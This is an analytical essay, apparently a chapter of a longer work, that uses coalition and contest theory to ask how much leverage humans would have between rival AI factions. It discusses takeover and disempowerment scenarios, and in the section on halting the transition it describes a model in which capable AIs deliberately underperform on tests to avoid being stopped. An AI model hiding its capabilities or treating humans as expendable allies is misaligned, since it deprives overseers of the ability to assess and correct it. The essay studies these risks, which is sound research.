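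Luxembourg had influence that neither index measures. When France boycotted the Council in 1965, Luxembourg's prime minister, Pierre Werner, kept the two sides talking and proposed the compromise that ended the crisis. He could do this because both sides trusted him. Humans might be useful to AI factions as go-betweens even when they are too weak to change the outcome of a fight, but only if the factions want a settlement they cannot reach by themselves.

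### From votes to force

In a vote, 51 beats 49 every time. In a war, the side with 51 percent of the strength may lose through bad luck, poor information or mistakes. Economists describe this with a *contest success function*, a formula that turns the rivals' strengths into their chances of winning. The most common one is the ratio form:

A's chance of winning = A^m / (A^m + B^m)

where A and B are the two sides' strengths. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, credits this formula to the economist Gordon Tullock, who used it to study people spending resources to win a prize such as a government favour. Hirshleifer applied it to conflicts more generally, including wars, lawsuits and election campaigns.

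The exponent m is the *decisiveness* of the contest, a name Hirshleifer used in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (2000). Suppose A is twice as strong as B. At m = 1, A wins two times in three. At m = 4, it wins 16 times in 17, and at m = 20, it loses about once in a million.

In *Technologies of Conflict*, Jia and Skaperdas (2011) describe one way to derive the formula. Each side's performance is its strength multiplied by a random factor, and the side that performs better wins. One particular distribution of the random factor gives exactly the ratio form, with luck mattering less as m rises. Strength becomes irrelevant as m approaches zero, and the stronger side becomes certain to win as m grows without limit. Hirshleifer notes that Frederick Lanchester's 1916 combat equations correspond to this second extreme, because the force that is larger after adjusting for fighting effectiveness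 always wins. The voting examples are also at this extreme.

How much are humans worth to one of two equal rivals? Let h be the human share of total strength, so that each AI faction has (1 − h)/2. If the humans join A, it has (1 + h)/2 and B still has (1 − h)/2. A's chance of winning is then

(1 + h)^m / ((1 + h)^m + (1 − h)^m).

If the humans join B instead, the two chances are reversed. The difference that the humans' choice makes to A's chance is therefore

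((1 + h)^m − (1 − h)^m) / ((1 + h)^m + (1 − h)^m).

When h is small, (1 + h)^m is close to 1 + mh, and (1 − h)^m is close to 1 − mh. The top of the fraction is then about 2mh and the bottom about 2, so the difference is about mh. The table gives exact values for h = 2 percent.

| Decisiveness m | A's chance with humans on its side | A's chance with humans on B's side | Difference in percentage points | m × h in percentage points |
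|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 49% | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 54% | 46% | 8 | 8 |
| 20 | 69% | 31% | 38 | 40 |
| 100 | 98% | 2% | 96 | 200 |

The rule works well while m × h is well below 1. It fails at m = 100 because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 100 points. These figures compare having the humans as allies with having them as enemies. If the humans would otherwise stay neutral, the gain is half as large. At m = 4, for example, human help raises A's chance from 50 to 54 percent, and keeping the humans neutral when they would otherwise have helped B also adds 4 points.

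Nobody knows what m would be in a war between AI factions. Jia and Skaperdas found few attempts to estimate contest success functions even for human wars, partly because good data are scarce. The main dataset on individual battles covers 1600 to 1989, and most of the battles in it lasted a day or less.

The decisiveness of a whole war can also differ from that of a single battle. Suppose a war consists of 101 independent battles, each with m = 1, and the side that wins most of them wins the war. With humans on its side, A has a 51 percent chance of winning each battle and about a 58 percent chance of winning the war. With humans on the other side, its chances are 49 percent and about 42 percent. The humans' choice changes A's chances by 2 points in each battle but by about 16 points in the war, so the war behaves as if m were 8. This happens because luck averages out over many battles, which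 it would not do in a war that one surprise attack could settle.

### Unequal rivals

Humans matter most when the AI factions are evenly matched. In the next table, the humans' share stays at 2 percent while the factions' split of the other 98 percent varies. The table shows by how many percentage points the humans' choice changes A's chance of winning.

| Strength of A and B | m = 1 | m = 4 | m = 20 |
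|---|---|---|---|
| 49 and 49 | 2 | 8.0 | 38 |
| 51 and 47 | 2 | 7.8 | 23 |
| 54 and 44 | 2 | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| 59 and 39 | 2 | 4.6 | less than 0.1 |
| 69 and 29 | 2 | 1.2 | practically 0 |

At m = 1 the effect is the same however unequal the factions are. A's chance of winning equals its share of total strength, so another 2 percent always adds 2 points. At m = 4 the effect shrinks slowly as the gap between the factions grows, and humans still matter somewhat when one faction is 50 percent stronger than the other. At m = 20 humans matter a great deal when the factions are equal, but the effect has almost disappeared by the time the factions have 54 and 44 percent of total strength.

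For small h, the values in the table are close to

m × h × p(1 − p) / (a × b),

where a and b are the factions' shares of total strength and p is A's chance of winning if humans stay out. Between equals, p is one half, a and b are each nearly one half, and the formula reduces to m × h. When A is much stronger and m is above 1, p(1 − p) shrinks faster than a × b, because the result is nearly certain whatever the humans do.

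A higher m therefore concentrates human influence in close contests without raising it overall. If every division of the 98 percent between the factions were equally likely, the humans' choice would change A's chance of winning by about 2 points on average, whether m was 1, 4 or 20. That average would come from a modest effect in almost every war when m is low, and increasingly from a large effect in a few close wars as m rises.

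Close contests may also be less likely to last when decisiveness is high. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), Hirshleifer modelled rivals that divide their resources between production and fighting, with no authority above them. They can keep coexisting only if decisiveness is low enough. Otherwise the arrangement collapses, for example into a hierarchy under one rival. If AI factions resemble these rivals, the near-ties in which human support would be worth 38 points are also the most likely to end quickly. At m = 1 a balance could last much longer, but human support would be worth only 2 points.

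All these figures depend on the ratio form, in which only relative strength counts. Hirshleifer proposed an alternative in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two strengths:

A's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(k(B − A)))

where e is about 2.718 and k plays a role similar to that of m. Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to suit open battlefields, full information and forces that don't tire. He thought the difference form more suitable where the losing side has refuges, information is poor and the winner gets tired or distracted.

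The choice between the ratio and difference forms matters a good deal for a small ally. If both AI factions became ten times as strong while human strength stayed the same, the humans' effect would fall to about a tenth under the ratio form. Under the difference form, their effect between equal rivals would not change, because human help would still give A the same absolute lead. A fixed number of soldiers seems unlikely to matter as much between large armies as between small ones, so the ratio form is probably the safer guide if AI strength grows quickly.

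Both formulas can also allow for advantages other than size. Jia and Skaperdas describe a version of the ratio form that multiplies each side's term by a constant, for instance to account for one side being the defender. Suppose A and B are equally large, but A's position doubles its odds, so that it would win two times in three without human involvement. At m = 4 and h = 2 percent, the humans' choice of side changes A's chance of winning by about 7 percentage points, compared with 8 when neither faction has an advantage. A moderate advantage therefore does little to reduce human influence.

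### Preferences and uncertain strength

Humans score only one third on the index at 49–49–2, even though their choice settles almost everything in a very decisive war, because the index also counts cases in which A and B join each other. If the two factions would never do that, whichever one the humans join wins, so humans always decide the outcome, but they never do if the factions would always rather join each other than the humans. One third is an average over a range of possible relationships, and the actual relationship between two AI factions may be at either end.

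Both indices leave out preferences on purpose. Banzhaf wanted to know whether voting rules were fair, so he measured only the power that comes from the rules. He acknowledged that a voter's real ability to change a particular election also depends on other things, such as how strong the parties are in different areas. Leaving out preferences makes sense for someone designing a constitution, who cannot know what future voters will want, but it is less useful for predicting a conflict between factions whose aims are partly known.

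We can add preferences by placing the parties on a line according to their aims and letting support for a proposal spread from one end. At 49–49–2, any two parties form a majority, so the party in the middle is always pivotal. Humans are therefore always pivotal if their aims lie between those of the two factions, but never pivotal if the factions have more in common with each other than with humans, because one of the factions is then in the middle. In *A Comparison of Power Indices and a Nonsymmetric Generalization*, Shapley (1977) set out a version of the Shapley–Shubik index that accounts for these ideological differences.

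Humans also lose the middle position if they have only one acceptable partner, as when B would kill them and A would ignore them. The order on the line is then humans, A, B, and A is always pivotal. The humans' index is therefore zero, although their help may still decide whether A beats B. The index measures whose support others have to win, which can differ from whose strength changes the result.

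The assumption that all coalitions are equally likely also fits election data poorly. It treats each voter as tossing a fair coin, which implies that large electorates produce many very close results. Gelman and colleagues tested this on American and European elections and found fewer close results than the model predicts. Assuming that every alignment is equally likely can therefore overstate how often anyone is pivotal. The data come from large electorates, though, and a conflict between two or three AI factions might be close for other reasons, such as rivals copying each other's technology.

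Gelman and colleagues define a bloc's power as one side's chance of winning with the bloc's support, minus its chance if the bloc supports the other side. The m × h rule estimates the same quantity, so the definition applies to votes and wars alike. It also shows what happens when nobody knows exactly how strong the factions are.

Suppose two AI factions, A and B, are at war and the stronger side always wins. Humans hold 2 percent of the total strength, A holds anywhere from 44 to 54 percent with equal probability, and B holds the rest. The humans' choice of side decides the war only if A's share is between 48 and 50 percent. That is 2 of the 10 possible points, or a 20 percent chance. If humans held 1 percent, the chance would be 10 percent. Gelman and colleagues make the same point about elections, where a bloc's power is roughly proportional to its votes as long as those votes are few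 compared with the uncertainty about everyone else's.

Uncertainty therefore removes the sudden drop from one third to zero. At 51–47–2, humans are a dummy player if everyone knows the strengths exactly. But if A's true strength could be anywhere from 46 to 56, with every value equally likely, humans again have a 20 percent chance of deciding the war, and each faction has a reason to care which side they take.

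A faction has to decide whether to seek allies before it knows whether it needs them, so bargaining depends on the uncertainty before the fight. If the factions could measure each other's strength only roughly, humans would have some influence across a wide range of estimated strengths. Very accurate measurements would bring back the sharp threshold, at least in a war where luck played little part, and a faction that knew it had 51 percent of the total strength could ignore humans.

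## Which partner the strong choose and what they pay

If two AI factions each hold 49 percent of the world's strength and humans hold 2 percent, any two of the three can beat the third. Each AI faction could therefore win with either humans or its rival. Several coalition theories predict that it would choose humans, because a weak partner is easier to dominate and would accept a smaller share. Their predictions vary much more on what humans would get in return, from almost nothing to more than half of everything.

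### Why a strong party may choose a weak partner

The American sociologist Theodore Caplow proposed a theory of three-party coalitions in 1956. *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* (Shenoy, 1978) restates it mathematically. In the theory, each party wants to control as many of the others as it can. It controls any weaker partner in its coalition and any party the coalition defeats.

Suppose the three parties have strengths of 4, 3 and 2. If the party with 3 joins the party with 4, they control the weakest, but the party with 3 has to obey its partner. If it joins the party with 2, it controls both of the others, so it refuses the strongest party and seeks the weakest. The party with 4 would accept either partner, and the party with 2 gains from joining either. Caplow therefore expected the weakest party to be in whichever coalition formed, though he could not say which partner it would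 choose.

The division of 49, 48 and 3 percent has the same structure, so Caplow's theory predicts that humans would be on the winning side. It predicts the same at 49–49–2, because two equal factions that allied would control humans but not each other, whereas either faction could control everyone by allying with humans. At 52–45–3 it predicts no coalition, because the strongest party needs no help and the other two cannot beat it.

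The political scientist William Riker made a similar prediction in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962). He argued that if winners take a fixed prize from losers and everyone knows how strong everyone is, a coalition will grow only until it is just large enough to win, because any further member would want a share and would leave fewer losers to take from. The two AI factions together would have 98 percent of total strength, far more than they need to win, while one faction and humans would have 51. Riker expected larger coalitions when the parties are unsure of one another's strength. A faction whose strength might be anywhere from 46 to 52 percent would want a larger margin than humans could provide.

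Both arguments assume a threshold to cross. Where there isn't one, strong parties may prefer to act alone. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, modelled AI agents that form teams for tasks and share the value of the result equally. In some cases a weak agent gains by joining a strong one, but the strong agent does better alone, so it keeps leaving and the weak one keeps following it. AI factions that were only trading or building might treat humans the same way.

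### The three-person duel

A weak party can also benefit from being the least dangerous. Suppose AI faction A always hits its target, faction B hits 80 percent of the time and humans hit 50 percent. They take turns shooting until one is left, and a coin toss decides whether A or B shoots before the other. Anyone may fire into the air.

A shoots at B first. If A killed the humans instead, B would have the next shot and an 80 percent chance of killing A. B shoots at A for a similar reason. The humans do best by firing into the air until A or B is dead, because then they get the first shot at the survivor.

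A survives the exchange with B 60 percent of the time: it wins whenever it shoots first, and also in the one case in five where B shoots first and misses. The humans then have a 50 percent chance of beating A with their only shot. If B is the survivor, they have about a 56 percent chance, since B may miss and give them another shot. Their overall chance of survival is

0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.56 = 0.52.

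A survives 30 percent of the time and B 18 percent, so the worst shot has the best odds.

However, humans who hit half the time are not very weak. If they hit only 5 percent of the time, their chance of survival falls to about 5 percent, even though A and B still shoot at each other first. With these hit rates for A and B, humans must hit at least 36 percent of the time to be the most likely survivors. Being weak keeps them from being the first target, but they still have to beat whichever of A and B is left or reach an agreement with it.

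### What happened in the laboratory

In 1957 the psychologists W. Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff tested Caplow's theory with a three-player board game. Each player had a weight, and each time the experimenter threw a die, all the players moved at once by the number thrown times their own weight. The first to reach home won 100 points, so the player with the highest weight was certain to win unless the other two formed an alliance. Any two players could form one at any point by agreeing how to split the prize. They then combined their progress and weights for the rest of the game.

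The players completed 90 games with each set of weights. The table gives the results Shenoy reports for the five sets with unequal weights.

| Weights | Alliance Caplow expected | Results in 90 games |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 1 | Either 2 with the 1 | 64 as expected, 15 between the two 2s, 11 with no alliance |
| 4, 3, 2 | The 4 or the 3 with the 2 | 59 between 3 and 2, 20 between 4 and 2, 9 between 4 and 3, 2 with no alliance |
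| 3, 2, 2 | The two 2s | 64 as expected, 25 between the 3 and a 2, 1 with no alliance |
| 3, 1, 1 | None | 62 with no alliance, 28 with one |
| 4, 2, 1 | None | 60 with no alliance, 30 with one |

The weights 2, 2 and 1 correspond to two equal AI factions and a weaker human side. The weakest player was in 81 percent of the alliances in those games and 90 percent in games with weights of 4, 3 and 2. If players had chosen partners at random, the weakest player would have been in 67 percent of alliances, since it belongs to two of the three possible pairs. Players did prefer weak partners, but less strongly than the raw counts suggest.

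In the last two rows, an alliance could not change who won, yet players formed one in about a third of the games. Shelly suggests in *A Test of a Stochastic Model of Coalition Formation Under Two Conditions* that they had learned from the other games to value alliances for their own sake.

Later experiments made the preference for weak partners look less reliable. Harold Kelley and A. J. Arrowood objected in 1960 that the players had mistaken weight for power. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, any two players can win together, so the player with 4 has no advantage once an alliance is going to form. Shelly reports that players who got more information were less likely to see a difference in power where none existed. When power did differ, the alliances Caplow predicted appeared, and they became more common as players repeated the game. In 1966 Vinacke and three colleagues explained the actual balance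 of power to some of their players. The explanation did not change the overall pattern, but the players who understood it best formed the three possible alliances about equally often.

In another 1966 experiment, Jerome Chertkoff changed the prize by having players choose a political candidate, who then had only some chance of winning office. When he raised the strongest player's chance, that player became the preferred partner.

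AI factions would probably understand their position at least as well as the best-informed of these players, so they may not share the other players' preference for weak partners. Chertkoff's result also suggests that a faction would find its rival more attractive as a partner if an alliance with humans might still lose the war. But the players were students competing for points, and none risked being destroyed.

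### Paying partners in proportion

In 1961 the sociologist William Gamson proposed that people expect their partners to demand a share of the prize in proportion to what they contribute. This rule answers the question Caplow left open. When the players' strengths are 4, 3 and 2, the weakest can expect 2/6 of the prize from an alliance with the strongest and 2/5 from an alliance with the middle player. It should therefore prefer the middle player, and the alliance between those two was the most common one in Vinacke and Arkoff's games.

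Under Gamson's rule, humans who bring 2 percent to a faction with 49 would get 2/51 of the prize, or about 4 percent. Their Shapley–Shubik index in the same game is 33 percent. The two figures differ partly because the index is an average taken before anyone knows which coalition will form. If all three pairs are equally likely and partners split the prize equally, humans get half the prize in two of the pairs and nothing in the third, which averages one third. Humans who have already joined the winning side would therefore get about 4 percent under Gamson's rule and 50 percent under an equal split.

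Laboratory results partly support both rules. In Vinacke and Arkoff's games, players with higher weights tended to get larger shares, but the correlation was low. Kline reviewed studies of triads with resources such as 4, 3 and 2 and found two conflicting patterns. In some studies, the two weaker players joined forces and divided the payoff in proportion to their resources. In others, all three pairs formed equally often and split the payoff equally, as the index would predict. Kline thought both patterns might have resulted from flaws in the experiments, such as the player with the most resources also having higher status in the group. In Preston's experiment, 40 groups of three played 30 games each, and players who allied with the weaker of their two opponents scored higher than those who chose the stronger one. That fits Gamson's rule better than an equal split, under which the partner's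 strength would not matter.

Evidence from coalition governments favours proportional rewards. In 1973, Eric Browne and Mark Franklin reported that parties in European coalitions received ministries closely in proportion to the seats they contributed, though small parties tended to get somewhat more than their share. Political scientists now call this pattern Gamson's law, and many find it puzzling because standard bargaining models predict that a party's share will depend on its bargaining power rather than its size. But parties in a parliament expect to bargain with one another again after the next election, and they have customs about what is fair. AI factions in a war might have no such expectation or customs.

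If proportional payment did apply, a faction's choice of partner would depend on how decisive the war was. If A allied with humans who held 2 percent of total strength, it would keep 96 percent of the prize if it won. At a decisiveness of 1, allying with humans or with B would be worth 49 percent of the prize on average, because A and B together would still lose to humans one time in 50. At a decisiveness of 4, A and the humans would win 54 percent of the time, so that alliance would be worth about 52 percent to A, compared with 50 percent and hardly any risk if it joined B. At a decisiveness of 20, the human alliance would be worth 66 percent. War also destroys things, so the contest would have to be fairly decisive before a faction preferred humans to its rival.

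### What an AI would pay for human work

So far, what humans receive has depended on how much they add to a fighting coalition. Mohseni considers what an AI would give humans for their work when there is no war. The AI in his model does not care about human welfare, so it gives up resources only to keep its own output high.

By his production rule, the AI's output is κ(1 − x) if it gives humans a share x and they cooperate. If it keeps everything and works alone, its output is κθ, with θ again standing for its independence from humans. Cooperation is therefore worth its price only if

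κ(1 − x) > κθ, or x < 1 − θ.

An AI that can produce 90 percent of its full output alone will give humans less than 10 percent of the resources. The share depends on how much output the AI would lose without people. Its capability, κ, appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so a more capable AI does not give humans a larger share.

Whether 10 percent is enough depends on how much humans can do with it. Mohseni assumes that AI makes humans' resources s times as productive, so humans need a share of 1/s to live as well as they did before AI. If s is 3, they need a third of all resources, and no deal can give them that once θ passes two thirds. If s is 10, they need only a tenth, and the limit rises to 0.9. An AI also gains nothing by giving humans less than the minimum that sustains their work, so if that minimum is 5 percent, it gives them nothing once θ passes 0.95.

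An AI in a strong bargaining position would offer humans less than this limit, giving them only enough to keep them working, or enough to leave them no worse off than if talks broke down. Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of assumptions. In 62 percent of them, some agreement could have left both sides better off than they would have been without each other, but the agreement they reached did so in only 37 percent. The AI's bargaining power accounts for the difference. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose and are not forecasts.

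Competition can raise the humans' share, x, to the full value of their cooperation. Suppose several AIs want humans as a partner and humans can work with only one. The winner produces κ(1 − x), and each loser produces κθ. Every AI keeps raising its offer as long as winning is better than losing, so bidding stops at x = 1 − θ, where the winner gains nothing from having won. If θ is 0.99, humans receive 1 percent of resources, and adding more bidders doesn't raise that share. Copies of one model, or AIs run by one developer, may not bid against each other at all.

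Humans have a second source of leverage if they can do damage. If a breakdown in talks would lead humans to destroy a fraction γ of the AI's full output, the AI will give up almost 1 − θ + γ of that output to avoid one. When θ is 0.95, a γ of 0.10 raises the most it would give up from 5 to 15 percent. But if humans can destroy only a fixed amount, γ shrinks as the AI's output grows.

### Suppliers who can be replaced

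Humans receive the value of their cooperation only if the AI has to buy it from all of them together. Suppose two identical countries can each supply an input that an AI needs. Each had a living standard of 100 before AI and would have 60 if talks failed. If one asks for a deal worth 90, the other can get the contract by asking for 80. They undercut each other until the deal is worth 60, which leaves both worse off than before AI, even if the AI could not function without the input. Mohseni proves this for two or more identical suppliers. A supplier does better if it controls a chokepoint, an input the AI cannot get from anyone else. Several suppliers can create a chokepoint by selling together.

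Mohseni also computes an example in which 5 percent of people control the chips and data centres that an AI depends on. Even if the AI does not care about them at all, they stay at least as well off as before AI until θ reaches 0.92. Everyone else already needs the AI to put a good deal of weight on human welfare when θ is only 0.5 to avoid ending up worse off. The results differ because he assumes that the majority has less bargaining power and would lose more if talks failed. With the small group's bargaining position, the majority would not depend on the AI's goodwill at θ = 0.5 either. But people whom an AI can easily replace with other people would probably have a weaker position.

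### What a rival would pay for victory

The limit of 1 − θ leaves out the effect of human support on a war. Suppose A and B are equally strong and certain to fight, and each knows that humans will join whichever makes the better offer. A offers humans a share y of everything if it wins. Let p be A's chance of winning with humans on its side and q its chance if they join B. The offer is worth making as long as

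(1 − y) × p ≥ q, so the highest offer is y = 1 − q/p.

With the ratio form of the contest success function and a human share h of total strength, this becomes

y = 1 − ((1 − h)/(1 + h))^m.

When humans have 2 percent, the highest offer is about 4 percent of the prize at m = 1, 15 percent at m = 4 and 55 percent at m = 20. The offer at m = 1 is exactly what Gamson's rule gives, because the chance of victory is then proportional to strength and a partner is worth its proportional share. A small ally is worth more than that when the contest is more decisive. Humans who contributed only 1 percent of an AI's output could therefore get far more than 1 percent of the resources if two evenly matched factions were about to fight a decisive war.

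Such an offer can be worth much less than it sounds, because humans collect only if their side wins. At m = 20, the 55 percent is worth about 38 percent on average. The gap between an offer and its average value is larger when the factions are unequal. If A has 54 percent and B has 44, A would offer at most 3 percent, since it will probably win anyway. B would promise up to 80 percent, but would have only a 4 percent chance of winning and being able to keep that promise. Because the weaker faction offers more, humans who accepted the highest bid would usually end up on the losing side.

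These figures also assume that the factions neither collude on their offers nor settle the war. An AI's need for human work is a steadier reason to pay humans, because that need remains when the AIs make peace.

### When competition among AIs serves people

Competition might also help people by giving them better advice. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) models a person who has to make a decision and can consult several AIs that know more than she does, each trying to influence her for its own purposes. The paper proves that under certain conditions she does almost as well as if she had one AI that shared her goals completely.

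The main condition is that her goals are close to some weighted average of the AIs' goals, which means they lie in or near the convex hull of those goals. Suppose a doctor is choosing between two drugs that are worth 0.6 and 0.4 to the patient. One AI has ties to the maker of the first drug and values the drugs at 0.9 and 0.1. Another has ties to the maker of the second and values them at 0.3 and 0.7. Neither AI shares the doctor's goals, but their values average exactly 0.6 and 0.4 because their biases cancel out.

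Let ε be the largest gap between the person's goals and the best average of the AIs' goals, with everyone's payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1. In one version of the theorem, the person tests all the AIs and then relies on the one that serves her best. If no AI can gain by changing how it answers, she gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned AI would give her.

In the proof, any of the AIs could have started giving ideal advice, and she would then have picked that AI. Since none did, ideal advice would not have made any of them better off, so it would not have raised any average of their payoffs. One such average nearly equals her own payoff, so ideal advice could not have helped her much.

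This works only if the AIs take one another into account. Collina and colleagues give an example in which a prosecutor and a defence lawyer advise a judge, and the advisers' goals add up exactly to the judge's. If each adviser acts as though the other did not exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, the defence lawyer reveals only part of the truth, and the judge gets a payoff of 5/3 instead of the possible 2.

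They also tested whether a good average is likely to exist. They had a language model score 1,000 moral scenarios under one set of instructions, then under 100 reworded versions. The weighted average of the 100 that best matched the original scores had about 52 percent less error than the best single version. For film ratings by real people, the reduction was more than 70 percent. But the reworded versions were small variations on a single instruction, and AIs that seriously disagree with people may not vary around the right answer in the same way.

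The convex-hull condition is hard to meet for humans between two AI factions. If one faction wants only paperclips and the other only pencils, every average of their goals gives no weight to what humans want. The theorem also assumes that the person makes the final decision and that the AIs can influence it only through what they tell her. It may apply to the competing AI products that people use now, whose makers want customers and mostly share those customers' goals. It does not apply to factions that can take what they want. It also does not cover people who want different things, because the model has a single user.

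### Could humans bargain as one bloc?

A faction would often need only some of the available humans. Suppose the AI factions have 49 and 48 percent, and three human countries have 1 percent each and must all pick a side. The weaker faction needs all three countries to win. The stronger one needs only two, so it can make them compete and ally with the two that demand the least. If the countries negotiated together, the stronger faction would have to meet the demands of all three or lose.

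Laboratory games suggest that communication helps the weaker players. In one type of game, a single player belongs to every winning coalition but needs only one of the others as a partner. That player earned more when it had more potential partners, and also when the players could not communicate. Its earnings rose from round to round without communication, as one would expect if the others were undercutting each other, but did not rise significantly when the players could communicate.

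Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, modelled a related conflict between people who oppose their replacement by AI and a movement that supports it. Each side can consist of several parts that fight one at a time, and a side loses when all its parts have lost. Against a strong enough opponent, the best strategy is complete unity. If the movement is united and twice as strong, their formula gives the people opposing it a 33 percent chance of winning if they are united, 24 percent if they are split into two equal parts, and 17 percent if they are split into three.

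In the model, every member has to agree to unite, and each loses something by doing so. Uniting three parts into one raises the chance of winning by about 17 percentage points, so a member that valued victory at 100 would accept a loss of 15 but not one of 20. Park and Tegmark identify five kinds of members who might refuse: those who care little about the future, those who underestimate the harm they face, those who expect to gain from the other side's victory, those who think defeat is certain and those who think victory is certain. They support the model with historical examples of divided movements but describe this evidence as preliminary.

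A human bloc choosing between AI factions would have particular trouble with people who expect to gain if the other side wins. If the factions have human owners, those owners and their governments are already on one side or the other. Even a faction without owners could offer one country protection from a neighbour, or a much larger share than that country would get from an agreement among all countries. Humans would also have to agree on which faction to support, whereas in Park and Tegmark's model they share an opponent.

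A smaller bloc seems more realistic. A few governments that control most of the world's advanced chip production could agree on terms much more easily than 8 billion people, and they would control a chokepoint, which workers in general do not. But a faction would have to make concessions only to those governments. Everyone else would depend on those governments to share what they received or to insist on terms that protected people outside their borders.

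## Whether promises to a weak ally hold

An AI faction that needed human help to beat its rival might promise a great deal in return. Humans would receive most of what they were promised only after the victory, when the faction no longer needed them. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms later. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that such problems are one of the main reasons states fight wars that leave both sides worse off, and Robert Powell developed the argument in 2006.

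### How a shift in power undoes a bargain

Suppose humans and an AI are dividing resources worth 100, of which 10 are available this year and 90 will come later. If they fight now, the war destroys a fifth of the resources and the winner gets the rest. Each side has a 50 percent chance of winning, so fighting is worth 40 to each. An even split would give each side 50, so both would prefer it to war.

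Now suppose the AI's chance of winning a war will rise to 90 percent by next year. Fighting over the remaining 90 would then be worth 64.8 to the AI, so it would leave humans no more than 25.2. Even if it gave them all of this year's 10, waiting would get them at most 35.2. Both sides would still prefer an even split to war, but nothing would hold the AI to that split next year, so humans do better by fighting now. Neither side has misjudged the other's strength or intentions.

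*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as a case of a state acting before a shift in power could happen. According to later work by Fearon, rivals may still avoid war by bargaining if power shifts gradually, so sudden jumps are more dangerous. AI capabilities may well improve in jumps.

Sometimes the bargain itself shifts the balance of power. In 1967, the high ground of the Golan Heights would have given whoever controlled it such a military advantage that no agreement to share control could have lasted. A swing ally faces the same problem. If two AI factions each have 49 percent of the world's strength and humans have 2 percent, humans who help one faction win remove the only party that could have stopped it from turning on them.

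As contests become more decisive, human help becomes more valuable to a faction, but humans become less able to enforce the faction's promises after it wins. Suppose faction A wins with human help and still has its 49 percent. Under the ratio form of the contest success function, humans would win a later fight against A about 4 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 1, and about once in 360,000 times at a decisiveness of 4. At a decisiveness of 1, a promise of 4 percent of the prize might hold without outside enforcement, because humans could expect about that much from fighting. At a decisiveness of 20, an evenly matched faction would offer humans up to 55 percent for their help, but humans would have practically no chance of enforcing the promise.

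To avoid the damage of a fight, A might leave humans somewhat more than they could win by fighting. But a very one-sided fight may do the stronger side little damage. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* illustrates this with people stepping on anthills, a case where bargaining models of war no longer apply.

### Halting the transition

Mohseni applies the commitment problem to AI development, replacing the option to start a war with an option for humans to stop development. In the first of two periods, humans and an AI agree on how to divide resources. Humans can then keep that agreement in place by halting the transition to a more capable and independent AI. If they let the transition continue, the two sides bargain again. By then the AI may need humans less, have more bargaining power and be able to do them more harm if talks fail.

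Suppose the first agreement gives humans 60 and the AI 40. The transition would raise the total to 300, but the second agreement would give humans only 20, so they halt the transition and the two sides together lose the additional 200. If the AI could bind itself in the first period to leave humans 70, it would keep 230, and both sides would be better off than if humans halted.

Mohseni proves that humans halt whenever the later agreement would give them less than the present one, and that a binding promise would prevent every halt that leaves both sides worse off than they could have been. An AI that cared enough about humans would leave them enough even without such a promise, but one that did not care would gain from being able to make it. Both sides therefore have reason to look for a way to make an AI's promises binding.

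Humans also have to know when to halt. If they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI has a reason to do badly on tests. Let V be what the AI gains if the transition continues, and η (eta) the chance that testers notice it is hiding its ability. Hiding is worthwhile if it costs the AI less than

(1 − η) × V.

If V is 100 and testers catch 30 percent of attempts, an AI benefits from hiding its ability if hiding itself reduces its payoff by less than 70. Mohseni shows that all highly capable AIs will then hide their ability, including those that mean well, provided such AIs are not too common. Humans could no longer rely on tests to decide when to halt, and catching an AI hiding its ability would not show that it was hostile. He therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

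His model has only one AI. If there were two rival factions, halting one would give the other the lead, so humans would have to halt both at about the same time. Humans with 2 percent of the world's strength could hardly do that by force. They would need to control something both factions depended on, such as chip production.

### Allies who can turn on each other

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), by Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models alliances whose members can't make binding promises. Each member has a fixed strength. Any group with more than half of the total strength can expel everyone else, and the expelled members lose all their power. The survivors can then expel one another by the same rule. Members want above all to avoid being expelled. They also want the surviving group to be as small as possible, because its members share the prize in proportion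 to their strength.

A coalition is *self-enforcing* if no smaller group inside it could expel the rest and then stay together. A single member is always self-enforcing, so the definition can be applied to pairs, then groups of three, and so on. The members who survive, called the ultimate ruling coalition, are the weakest self-enforcing group with more than half of the original strength. If no smaller group qualifies, everyone stays.

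The table applies these definitions to two AI factions, A and B, and humans.

| Strength of A, B and humans | What could happen | Who survives |
|---|---|---|
| 49.5, 48.5, 2 | Any two could expel the third, but the stronger of the two would then expel its partner | All three |
| 49, 49, 2 | A and B could expel humans, and neither could then expel the other | A and B |
| 51, 47, 2 | A could expel both of the others | A |

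In the first case, B refuses to help A expel humans because A would then have a majority, 49.5 of the remaining 98 percent, and B would be next. Humans refuse to help either faction expel the other for the same reason. Humans survive without a promise from anyone because their 2 percent keeps A from having a majority.

If A and B are exactly equal, they no longer have to fear each other and can safely get rid of humans. The economists prove that the model gives a single answer when no two groups have the same strength. That proof doesn't cover the case of 49, 49 and 2, but the definitions still give A and B as the answer. In the third case, A already has a majority, so it needs no allies.

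Humans have the same power index at 49, 49 and 2 as at 49.5, 48.5 and 2, since any two parties together can win in both cases. Yet humans survive in only one. Being pivotal makes them useful in forming a winning coalition, but it does not stop their partners from expelling them later.

With more AI factions, humans can survive even if they are dummy players, whose support never decides which coalition wins. Suppose three AI factions have 34, 32.5 and 31.5 percent and humans have 2. Any two of the factions can win without humans. But if the two weaker factions expelled both the strongest and humans, the one with 32.5 would then expel the one with 31.5. If they keep humans, the three have 66 percent together and no member has more than half of that. Any two of the three could expel the third, but the stronger of the two would then expel its partner, so the three stay together. By the paper's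 definitions, humans and the two weaker factions survive and the strongest faction does not.

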